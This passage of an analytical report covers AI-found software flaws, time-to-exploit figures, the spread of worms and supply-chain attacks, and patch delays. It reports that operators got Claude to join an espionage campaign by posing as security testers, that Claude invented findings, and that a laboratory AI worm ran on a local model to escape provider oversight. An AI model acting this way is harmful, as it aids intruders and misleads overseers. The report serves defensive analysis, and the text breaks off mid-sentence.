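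According to Cybernews, OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write exploits once a flaw is public. If so, restricting access to the strongest models would delay attacks on undiscovered flaws more than attacks on flaws that already have a fix.

Attackers already exploit new flaws quickly, even where there is no proof that they use AI. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. According to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported in November 2026 that an attack framework had exploited already patched flaws without human input.

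### Which findings others have confirmed

Some of the headline numbers have been checked more thoroughly than others. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the results up to 22 May. The table shows them alongside OpenAI's.

| Finding | Number | Who made the judgement |
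|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaws found with Glasswing partners | Over 10,000 | Anthropic and the partners |
| High or critical flaws in open-source projects | 6,202 | Mythos Preview (an estimate) |
| Real flaws among the 1,752 of these that people assessed | 1,587 | Mostly outside security firms |
| High or critical flaws among the same 1,752 | 1,094 | Mostly outside security firms |
| High-severity Firefox flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
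| Linux flaws with working exploits from GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | OpenAI |

Anthropic expects about 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws to prove high or critical in severity, because reviewers confirmed 62.4 per cent of those they assessed. This assumes that the assessed flaws are typical of the rest, which they may not be, since Anthropic's policy is to send reviewers the most serious findings first.

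The model also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. About 31 per cent of those that proved real were less serious than it had estimated. In an earlier check, in April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the later one comes from a much larger sample.

The Firefox result is the best confirmed because Mozilla rated the flaws itself (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, which gives outside support for a small part of the total. Outside testers agree that the models have improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found Mythos Preview better than earlier models,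 and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar advance in the general model that OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber on.

Outsiders cannot yet check many of the claims, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic therefore published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Once it releases one of these reports, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April, but not that its contents are correct.

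### More disclosed flaws, few known attacks

The number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Many of the flaws that AI finds are ten or twenty years old, so the increase does not mean that software has become worse.

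Google's researchers identified some of the flaws as probably discovered by AI. Half of these lead to remote code execution, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The researchers attribute much of the difference to people directing AI agents at critical code. They also say public data undercount AI discoveries because CVE records have no standard label for them.

Google observed exploitation of only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But the number of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or from about 11 to 18 a month. Exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited n-days must have risen from about 3 to 7. Google's researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers analyse patches, but these totals cannot prove it.

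Carlini and colleagues call any undiscovered flaw a zero-day, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. The previously unknown flaws that OpenAI found in Linux therefore do not raise Google's count unless attackers exploit them before a patch is available.

Maintainers of some projects appear able to keep up. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

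### What time-to-exploit figures measure

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or fix to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report on the break-ins the company investigates, estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The Japanese technology site @IT reports this estimate in *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い VPNの脆弱性やActive Directoryを悪用するランサムウェアの実態と対策* (2026).

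The security company Rapid7 measures a different interval, the days between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. A flaw may enter the catalogue well after the first attack, and this measure can hardly fall below zero even if attackers started months before publication. The 43-day figure that CISA took from Verizon's data measures how long owners need to fix a flaw.

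Mandiant's mean can fall even if nobody writes exploits faster. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the fix and five others 16 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, although no attack happened around seven days before the fix. If attackers then exploit five more flaws 30 days before the fix, the mean drops to about minus 15 days. Attackers have used more zero-days, but they have not become quicker at turning a patch into an exploit.

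The average time to exploit includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. At Google's rate for 2026, those are about ten of every 4,300 disclosed flaws, or less than 1 per cent. An owner who reads that the average is negative could wrongly conclude that attackers have already used most new flaws. The share of all disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within a day, a week or a month would be more useful.

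The data also make the exploitation of recent flaws look faster than it is. By September 2026, a flaw disclosed in August could have a time to exploit of at most a few weeks, and slower attacks on it would not yet appear in the data. For the same reason, the 0.23 per cent will probably rise as attackers exploit more of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

How much of the change is due to AI remains unclear. Rapid7 credits AI and automation with speeding up attacks in 2025. Yet *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, when attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average. The true share may be higher, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Mandiant's figure covers 2025, before Mythos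 Preview existed. The clearest evidence that AI shortens the work therefore comes from the companies' own tests.

Faster exploits also affect only some break-ins. Exploits were the way in for 32 per cent of the 2025 cases in which Mandiant could identify how attackers gained access, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Rapid7 attributed 25 per cent of cases to exploits and 44 per cent to attackers logging in to valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication.

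### When several teams find the same flaw

Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. By convention they publish it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Secrecy protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw.

Estimates from 2017 suggested that this was fairly safe. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile within a year, and that an exploit and its flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined over 4,000 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year. Their rate may be higher partly because many people search that software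 and report what they find, while the RAND exploits came from a private collection.

OpenAI's Linux run points to more overlap. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360, or 38 per cent, were already known to someone. That share is not a yearly rate like those from 2017, and OpenAI may have found some of the 360 in its own earlier runs. The Linux kernel also attracts far more searchers than most software, so overlap elsewhere is probably smaller.

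A flaw is more likely to be rediscovered when more teams look for it. If ten teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. However, teams using the same model are not independent. Anthropic assigned each agent a different file because agents might otherwise find the same flaw hundreds of times. Almost everyone who uses a given model will therefore find some of the same flaws and miss others until a better model is released. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview before GPT-6 Cyber found a further 81.

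More teams are getting similar models. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to FeedBagel's *Project Glasswing expands to 150 organizations across 15+ countries*. In August, Anthropic then made a successor model available through a commercial security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

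This makes a backlog of unreported flaws more dangerous. In May, Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about 827 confirmed flaws, all rated high or critical. Reporting them faster would give others less time to find and exploit them first, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Rediscovery can also hurt attackers. When a maintainer finds and fixes a flaw that spies have been using in secret, the spies' exploit stops working on every patched machine.

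## How one exploit reaches many systems

An attacker whose exploit works on one machine still has to get it to the others that run the same software. Attackers can send it to each target from machines they control, write a program that copies itself from victim to victim, or hide malicious code in a package or web script that users fetch themselves. Each of these methods had reached tens of thousands of systems before AI could write a working exploit.

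### Attacking from a central point

The most direct method is to find the machines that run the software and attack them one after another. Finding them is quick. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver calculated in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that a single 622-megabit-per-second connection could probe every IPv4 address in roughly two hours. Public surveys such as Netcraft's may already list suitable targets, so attackers can sometimes skip the scan.

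The attack then proceeds at a steady rate. If the attackers can try 10,000 targets an hour, they can try all 40,000 exposed systems in four hours. Twice as many attacking machines would reduce that to two hours.

The React2Shell flaw of December 2025 led to a mass campaign of this kind. It affected React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. The Hacker News (2025) reports that within hours of the announcement, Amazon saw attack attempts from infrastructure associated with two Chinese hacking groups. Five other companies recorded attacks. The Shadowserver Foundation counted 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 on 7 December, a fall of 63 per cent.

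Most of that fall probably came from owners patching their systems. But the count covers addresses that looked vulnerable to a scanner, so an owner who blocked the scanner would also drop out of it. Attackers who break in by hand often close the hole behind them, as Staniford and colleagues note, so some machines may have dropped out because they had been compromised. The count doesn't measure how many victims there were, but it does show that tens of thousands of systems were still exposed when several groups were already attacking. The reported evidence does not link the speed of these attacks to AI.

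### Code that spreads itself

A worm turns each victim into a new attacker, so its spread accelerates. The basic model comes from the study of epidemics:

di/dt = βi(1−i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds and infects per unit of time at the start of the outbreak. While i is small, the infected share grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/β units of time. Growth then slows because only a fraction 1−i of the vulnerable machines that each copy finds are not yet infected. The solution is an S-shaped curve, i = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t−T))), where T is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected.

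For a worm that tries addresses at random, three quantities set β:

β = scans per second from each copy × vulnerable machines ÷ possible addresses

If some attempts fail on vulnerable machines, β falls in proportion. When a flawed product runs on twice as many machines, the worm has twice as many potential victims and, by the same formula, the number of infected machines doubles in half the time.

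Slammer is a good test. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database through a flaw that already had a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that each copy sent an average of 4,000 scans a second early in the outbreak. With 4.3 billion possible addresses, β is about 0.07 per second, so the number of infections would double about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The two figures would agree if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable, which is plausible because the count of 75,000 is a minimum.

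At that rate, the model predicts that the worm would spread from a single machine to 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in under three minutes. The researchers put the actual time at less than ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, shows that the model fits roughly the first 40 seconds, after which copies of the worm began to compete for network capacity. If 75,000 copies had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, they would have sent 300 million scans a second in total, but the measured total levelled off at a little over 55 million. Even at the lower rate, the worm could send as many scans as there are IPv4 addresses in less than 80 seconds.

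Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, infected more machines than Slammer but spread far more slowly. Each copy had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could do anything else. Slammer's entire code fitted into one packet of 404 bytes that needed no reply, so a copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
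|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | At least 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Scans per second from each copy | About 6 | About 4,000 |
| Doubling time from the formula | 23 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Doubling time that researchers reported | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

Published estimates of Code Red's doubling time differ. Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to scans that arrived at one site and obtained a β of 1.8 per hour, which matches the formula and gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues estimated 37 minutes.

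When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, the fitted β was only about 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to slightly under 40 per cent of July's. Patching had therefore reduced the number of possible victims and slowed the worm, whose doubling time rose to about an hour. Like vaccination, patching gives some protection to those who have not done it.

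The model assumes that any machine can reach any other, that the vulnerable population stays the same during the outbreak, and that every copy scans equally fast. Slammer's copies scanned at different speeds because bandwidth limited them. Firewalls stop some machines from reaching others, but some worms got round them. Code Red II, which exploited the same flaw as Code Red, sent seven eighths of its scans to addresses close to its own, so a copy that got inside an organisation could quickly infect neighbouring machines. Nimda spread by at least five routes, including email, which many firewalls let through.

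Faster worms also reduced the protection that software gained from being rare. Attackers had seen little point in writing worms for populations of fewer than about 20,000 machines, because random scans seldom hit one. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. The Witty worm confirmed the danger in March 2004 by infecting about 12,000 machines that ran one company's security products.

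### Preparing the target list in advance

A random-scanning worm spends most of its time infecting the first small share of vulnerable machines. If there are 300,000 such machines and each copy of the worm makes 100 scans a second, then according to the model it takes about 35 minutes to infect 90 per cent of them, including 22 minutes to infect the first 10,000.

Before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues proposed that attackers could avoid this delay by collecting a list of likely targets in advance. In their simulation of the same population, a worm making 100 scans a second took just under an hour to infect almost every machine. With a list of 10,000 targets and copies that avoided repeating each other's scans, it took about 15 minutes.

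The researchers then considered an attacker who lists every server of the relevant type before the attack. In 2002 the addresses of all 12.6 million web servers would have fitted into 48 megabytes. If each copy of the worm infected ten others, it could reach 3 million vulnerable servers within seven generations, which the researchers estimated would take under 30 seconds. This theoretical estimate assumes a compact worm and good connections, and the researchers admit that interference between copies is hard to analyse. Slammer showed no sign of using such a list.

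More than two decades before AI wrote exploits, attackers could compromise most of the systems that shared a flaw within minutes. AI could hardly make an attack like Slammer spread faster, because one identical packet worked on every vulnerable system and the network itself limited the speed.

### Code that users fetch themselves

An attacker who compromises a shared package or script does not need to find the victims, because the supplier's customers fetch the code. The code spreads further when the supplier has more customers, and faster when they fetch it more often. A developer receives a new version of a package at the next installation or update. A script that web pages load from a supplier's server reaches visitors as soon as they open a page.

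In November 2026 the security researcher Scott Helme found hostile code in 188 script files from Optimizely, whose customers use its scripts to compare versions of their web pages. Hackaday reports that the files belonged to 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and the bank HSBC. The attacker got in through a flaw in Optimizely's own product. The code copied payment card details, replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's, and sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to pages that tried to exploit their devices.

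Helme estimated that the hostile code went out in about 34 million page visits. The attacker received only about $7,000 in cryptocurrency, plus an unknown number of card details. One person can make many visits, and few visitors were sending cryptocurrency at that moment. Reaching many people therefore does not guarantee large losses, although the victims here may have lost more than the attacker visibly earned.

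Website owners could have blocked the main part of the attack without relying on Optimizely. That part came from the attacker's own domain, and site owners can send browsers a strict list of the domains from which a page may load code. Only 24 of the affected sites had a list that would have blocked it. A similar attack through the script service polyfill.io had affected more than 100,000 sites in 2024.

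Central distribution also makes clean-up easier. Once the supplier removes the hostile script, new page visits are safe, whereas a worm keeps spreading from infected machines. Packages are harder to recall because copies remain on the machines that installed them. They can also carry worms such as Shai-Hulud, which appeared in the npm registry in September 2025. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their other packages.

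### Adapting the attack to each target

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits and fails on any machine that isn't vulnerable to at least one of them. A program that can examine each machine and devise a suitable attack could spread across machines with different vulnerabilities.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory test of this idea. Earlier research had covered AI agents that copy themselves in a controlled task, and hostile prompts that pass from one AI application to another. In this experiment, an AI agent had to break into other machines over a network, install its own code on them and start further copies. The agent used a freely available model running inside the network, so no AI company could have monitored it or cut it off.

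The test network held 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 seven-day runs. On average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. In some runs, it spread for seven generations. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

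The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers made no attempt to hide the worm, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would do on a well-kept company network. The worm was also slow. It took up to a week to spread from one machine to about 20, which is just over four doublings, so each doubling took up to 39 hours on average. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. The comparison is rough, because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of targets, but the gap is enormous.

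An adaptive worm can infect any machine with a flaw it can exploit, which raises β, but it makes far fewer attempts because a model has to work on each one, which lowers β. How quickly it spreads depends largely on how well it chooses its targets. Slammer chose targets at random and needed about 57,000 scans to hit one vulnerable machine. Suppose instead that each copy of an AI-driven worm works from a list of likely vulnerable machines, tries one every ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Then β is 3 per hour and the number of copies doubles every 14 minutes, which is faster than Code Red.

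These numbers are invented, and they depend on every copy having enough computing power to run a model. Most machines lack the specialised processors that make this practical. Infected machines that have them could run the model for other copies, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, but the capacity of those machines would then limit how many attempts the whole worm could make.

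Real attackers have used AI to adapt a single method to different victims, though with more human direction than in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one successful way in and tried it on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with slight changes for each. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. The account omits how many companies the criminal broke into, so it shows how quickly attackers can repeat a method but not how often the repeated attack succeeds.

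### Doing the work after a break-in

In most attacks, someone who has broken in must still explore the victim's network, find valuable data and steal it or lock it up. Anthropic names two historical limits on the scale of attacks, the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled operators. An extortion gang with access to 10,000 machines has had to choose which victims to pursue. If AI does the operators' work, the gang can pursue more victims at once.

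Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how attackers divided this work between people and AI. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It links the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to be security testers.

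According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the AI moved from scanning to exploitation, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or took data out. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Extracting and sorting the contents of a database took the AI another two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

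At the upper end of those ranges, an operator spends half an hour per victim on these two stages and could handle 16 victims in an eight-hour day if enough agents work in parallel. Checking the results would reduce that number. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

The campaign was broad for an espionage operation but far smaller than React2Shell. The operators selected each target, and the AI looked for a way into each one separately, without a common exploit that would have exposed thousands of organisations at once. Anthropic's figures come from its own records of Claude's use, which outsiders cannot check.

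Data theft from a shared service comes closer to systemic risk. In the 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a provider of online business software and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

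*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), an analysis for the security company Sysdig, describes an extortion attack in which an AI agent did most of the work. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. The agent used a known flaw to break into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then attacked a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. In total, it ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When one login failed, it worked out the cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later.

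According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person still set up the infrastructure, supplied the first credentials and chose the victim. The attack also did not spread. Clark describes one entry server and one database server, and his references to planted text and a "jail" suggest that the entry server was a decoy for observing attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July 2026 with ransomware that targets AI model files.

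Clark argues that agents make it almost free to try every old exploit against every exposed machine, so neglected systems will face more attacks. This is still a forecast, since JadePuffer attacked only a few chosen machines. The forecast is plausible for flaws with simple exploits, but ordinary scanning programs have long been able to attack those flaws without AI.

Broader data suggest that attackers use AI after breaking in as well as before. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a standard catalogue of attack methods with the techniques of attackers who misused Claude. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. One of its main findings is that attackers use AI in the later and more complex stages of an attack, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Anthropic selected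 accounts for which it had enough detail, so the sample may favour longer and more elaborate operations.

### What keeps attacks small

Unreliable attack code has stopped or slowed many attacks. In the first version of Code Red, a programming error made all copies try the same sequences of addresses, so it never infected many machines. Code Red II infected Windows 2000 machines but crashed those that ran Windows NT. A crash can interrupt a service as badly as a break-in, but it gives the attacker no access and alerts the owner. An agent that first tests an exploit on a copy of the target could avoid some of these failures.

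AI also makes mistakes. JadePuffer's agent generated a random encryption key and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. ZeroFox (2026), a security company, considers the code that such agents produce unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that do not work. It had not seen ready-made kits for this type of attack on sale. Errors like these hurt the criminals' business, because victims have no reason to pay someone who cannot return their data, but the victims still lose the data.

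Network operators can block an attack for many customers at once if they recognise it in time. Within an hour of Slammer's release, many sites were blocking the port it used, a numbered channel for a particular type of traffic. This relieved the congestion, but the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine long before then. Slammer was also unusually easy to block because few essential services used that port. Operators cannot block all web traffic to stop an exploit like React2Shell, so they have to pick out the hostile requests.

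AI may make such filters less effective. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers could vary an exploit in the same way. Dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials and patching would still block an adaptive worm's routes, because these defences do not depend on recognising its code.

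Attackers who use a commercial model also depend on the company that runs it. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign as it identified them over ten days. Bans at that pace can interrupt a long operation but can't stop anything that spreads in minutes. One political activist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which avoided the risk to his own account. If attackers run a model on their own machines, no outside provider can shut it off.

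Many attackers also have good reason to limit their number of victims, because each additional victim is another chance for someone to notice the attack. If every victim has an independent 1 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 26 per cent with 30 victims and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. One detection can be enough to prompt a patch. Spies who want to remain in a network for years therefore depend on deception, as Healey explains.

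Spies do sometimes break into many systems at once. Healey cites Hafnium, a group linked to China that broke into tens of thousands of machines. The US Justice Department obtained a court order that let officials remove the group's malware from victims' computers.

A large attack can also be hard to detect if it spreads slowly. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that does not scan for targets and spreads only when machines are already communicating, for example when someone downloads a file from another user. They estimated that such a worm could have infected more than 10 million machines through the file-sharing networks of 2002. Automatic defences triggered by sudden bursts of scanning would miss it.

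## How fast fixes are written and installed

A fix protects a machine only once the machine is running it. Before that, someone has to report the flaw, confirm it, repair the code and release a new version. Distributors and hosting companies may then have to repackage that version before owners can install it and restart the program. AI has sped up the search for flaws and can draft repairs, but there are still delays before people check the reports and owners install the finished patches.

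### Waiting for a repair

Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public record of how reports turn into fixes. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for its work on open-source software:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
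| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws and less than 2 per cent of the possible flaws.

The patched share was even lower in May, when Anthropic's page listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled between 22 May and 2 November, from 1,499 to 4,458, because each day Anthropic sent about 21 reports while maintainers patched about three flaws. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the list, even if no new reports arrived.

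This somewhat overstates the backlog, because some reports are mistaken or describe flaws that a project does not consider worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Anthropic's records are also inconsistent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws in the company's detailed ledger in September, when its summary page listed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, which may explain part of the gap.

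Much of the delay comes before any repair begins. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Delay can also make reports redundant. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

Maintainers also have to do their own checking, often as volunteers. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that human capacity to assess reports cannot grow with the number of AI-generated ones. It cites the closure of two reporting programmes, HackerOne's IBB and the one for the data-transfer tool cURL. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects.

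In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it will rise as maintainers finish the slower patches.

### Repairs written by AI

AI systems could already write some patches in 2025. In August of that year DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of those. Two months later Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes and tests patches. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed each one.

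Businesses have since used AI to repair their own code much faster than volunteers have repaired open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that businesses can change their own code at once, while volunteer maintainers have to find time for outside reports and coordinate releases. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that writing a fix is often not the slowest step.

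Anthropic now sends maintainers a suggested patch with its report when its tools produce one. This saves maintainers some work, but they still have to decide whether the change is safe for everyone who uses the software.

### Repackaging, installing and restarting

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a web server. It issued new versions of PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and a minimal source-code fix for 7.4 to 8.1, but no fix for older versions. Many hosting companies still run those older versions for their customers.

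The French company OVHcloud hosts more than 6 million websites on about 5,000 servers and offers 15 versions of PHP. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that the official fix was nearly 3,000 lines long and did not fit the oldest versions, so its engineers wrote their own. Every version passed automated tests, but independent reviewers then found two defects, one of which could have corrupted data from a visitor's session. The company corrected both and installed the new versions in stages, beginning with servers that carry no customer sites. AI-written patches need the same kind of review because automated tests can miss such defects.

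The hosting company Webglobe updated the supported PHP versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours but needed almost two days for the oldest versions, according to Lupa.cz's *Záplaty vyšly. Jenže ne pro všechny*. The servers that distribute PHP packages were overloaded, and one supplier had no fixed packages for three versions. Webglobe considered switching off sites that used the oldest versions until it had a patch.

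After a fix is installed, PHP keeps the old code in memory until someone restarts it (Help Net Security, *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*, 2026), so a server can have the fix on its disk and still be vulnerable. Webglobe's restarts made customers' sites briefly unavailable.

Fixes for software inside other products take longer still, because each manufacturer must add the fix to its own product. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google's Project Zero would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. CyberScoop reported that Google hoped this would encourage downstream manufacturers to prepare.

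Fixes are installed fastest when the supplier controls every copy. In October 2026, after a researcher showed that a certificate authority's secret keys had leaked, Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Most users had to do nothing. Programs other than browsers may keep trusting the certificates for much longer.

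### More patches than owners can handle

On 1 May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published "Prepare for a vulnerability patch wave", SQ Magazine reported. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI would expose flaws that had built up over years in all types of software. Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction", with a rush of updates for owners to install. The NCSC advised organisations to update internet-facing systems first, turn on automatic updates and replace products that no longer receive fixes, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale*.

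The number of flaws Microsoft fixed in its monthly releases rose quickly, from 398 in August to nearly 1,000 in September and 1,407 in October. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the October flaws at the time of release, but owners could not tell which others attackers would exploit later. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly fixes. NIST can no longer add details to every entry in the national database of flaws, so it now prioritizes flaws that attackers exploit and flaws in important software, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

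Companies have not sped up their patching to match vendors' faster fixes. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug maker Bayer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that firms normally allow seven to ten days to test a patch on a few machines and then install it more widely. A security manager quoted in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* said AI can help match patches to machines and identify the most urgent patches, but he stressed that customers don't install fixes any faster just because vendors release them faster.

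Patching was already getting slower. In Verizon's data, the median time to fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. These data predate the boom in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median organisation also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 instead of 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

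Verizon's 43-day median and its finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws probably measure different things. Otherwise they would conflict, because half of the flaws cannot have closed within 43 days if three quarters remain open. Verizon gives the median "by detection", which suggests that it counts each affected machine separately, while a flaw is fully fixed only when an organisation has patched its last copy. The median may also leave out machines that are still unpatched. In either case, it does not mean that half of all vulnerable machines are safe after six weeks.

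### The patch survival curve

The patch survival curve, S(t), gives the share of affected systems still unpatched t days after a fix comes out. It is more informative than the median time to patch. The security company Qualys used more than a billion records to calculate weekly values of S(t) for Verizon's report.

If owners patched at a constant rate, one number would describe the whole curve. With a half-life of h days,

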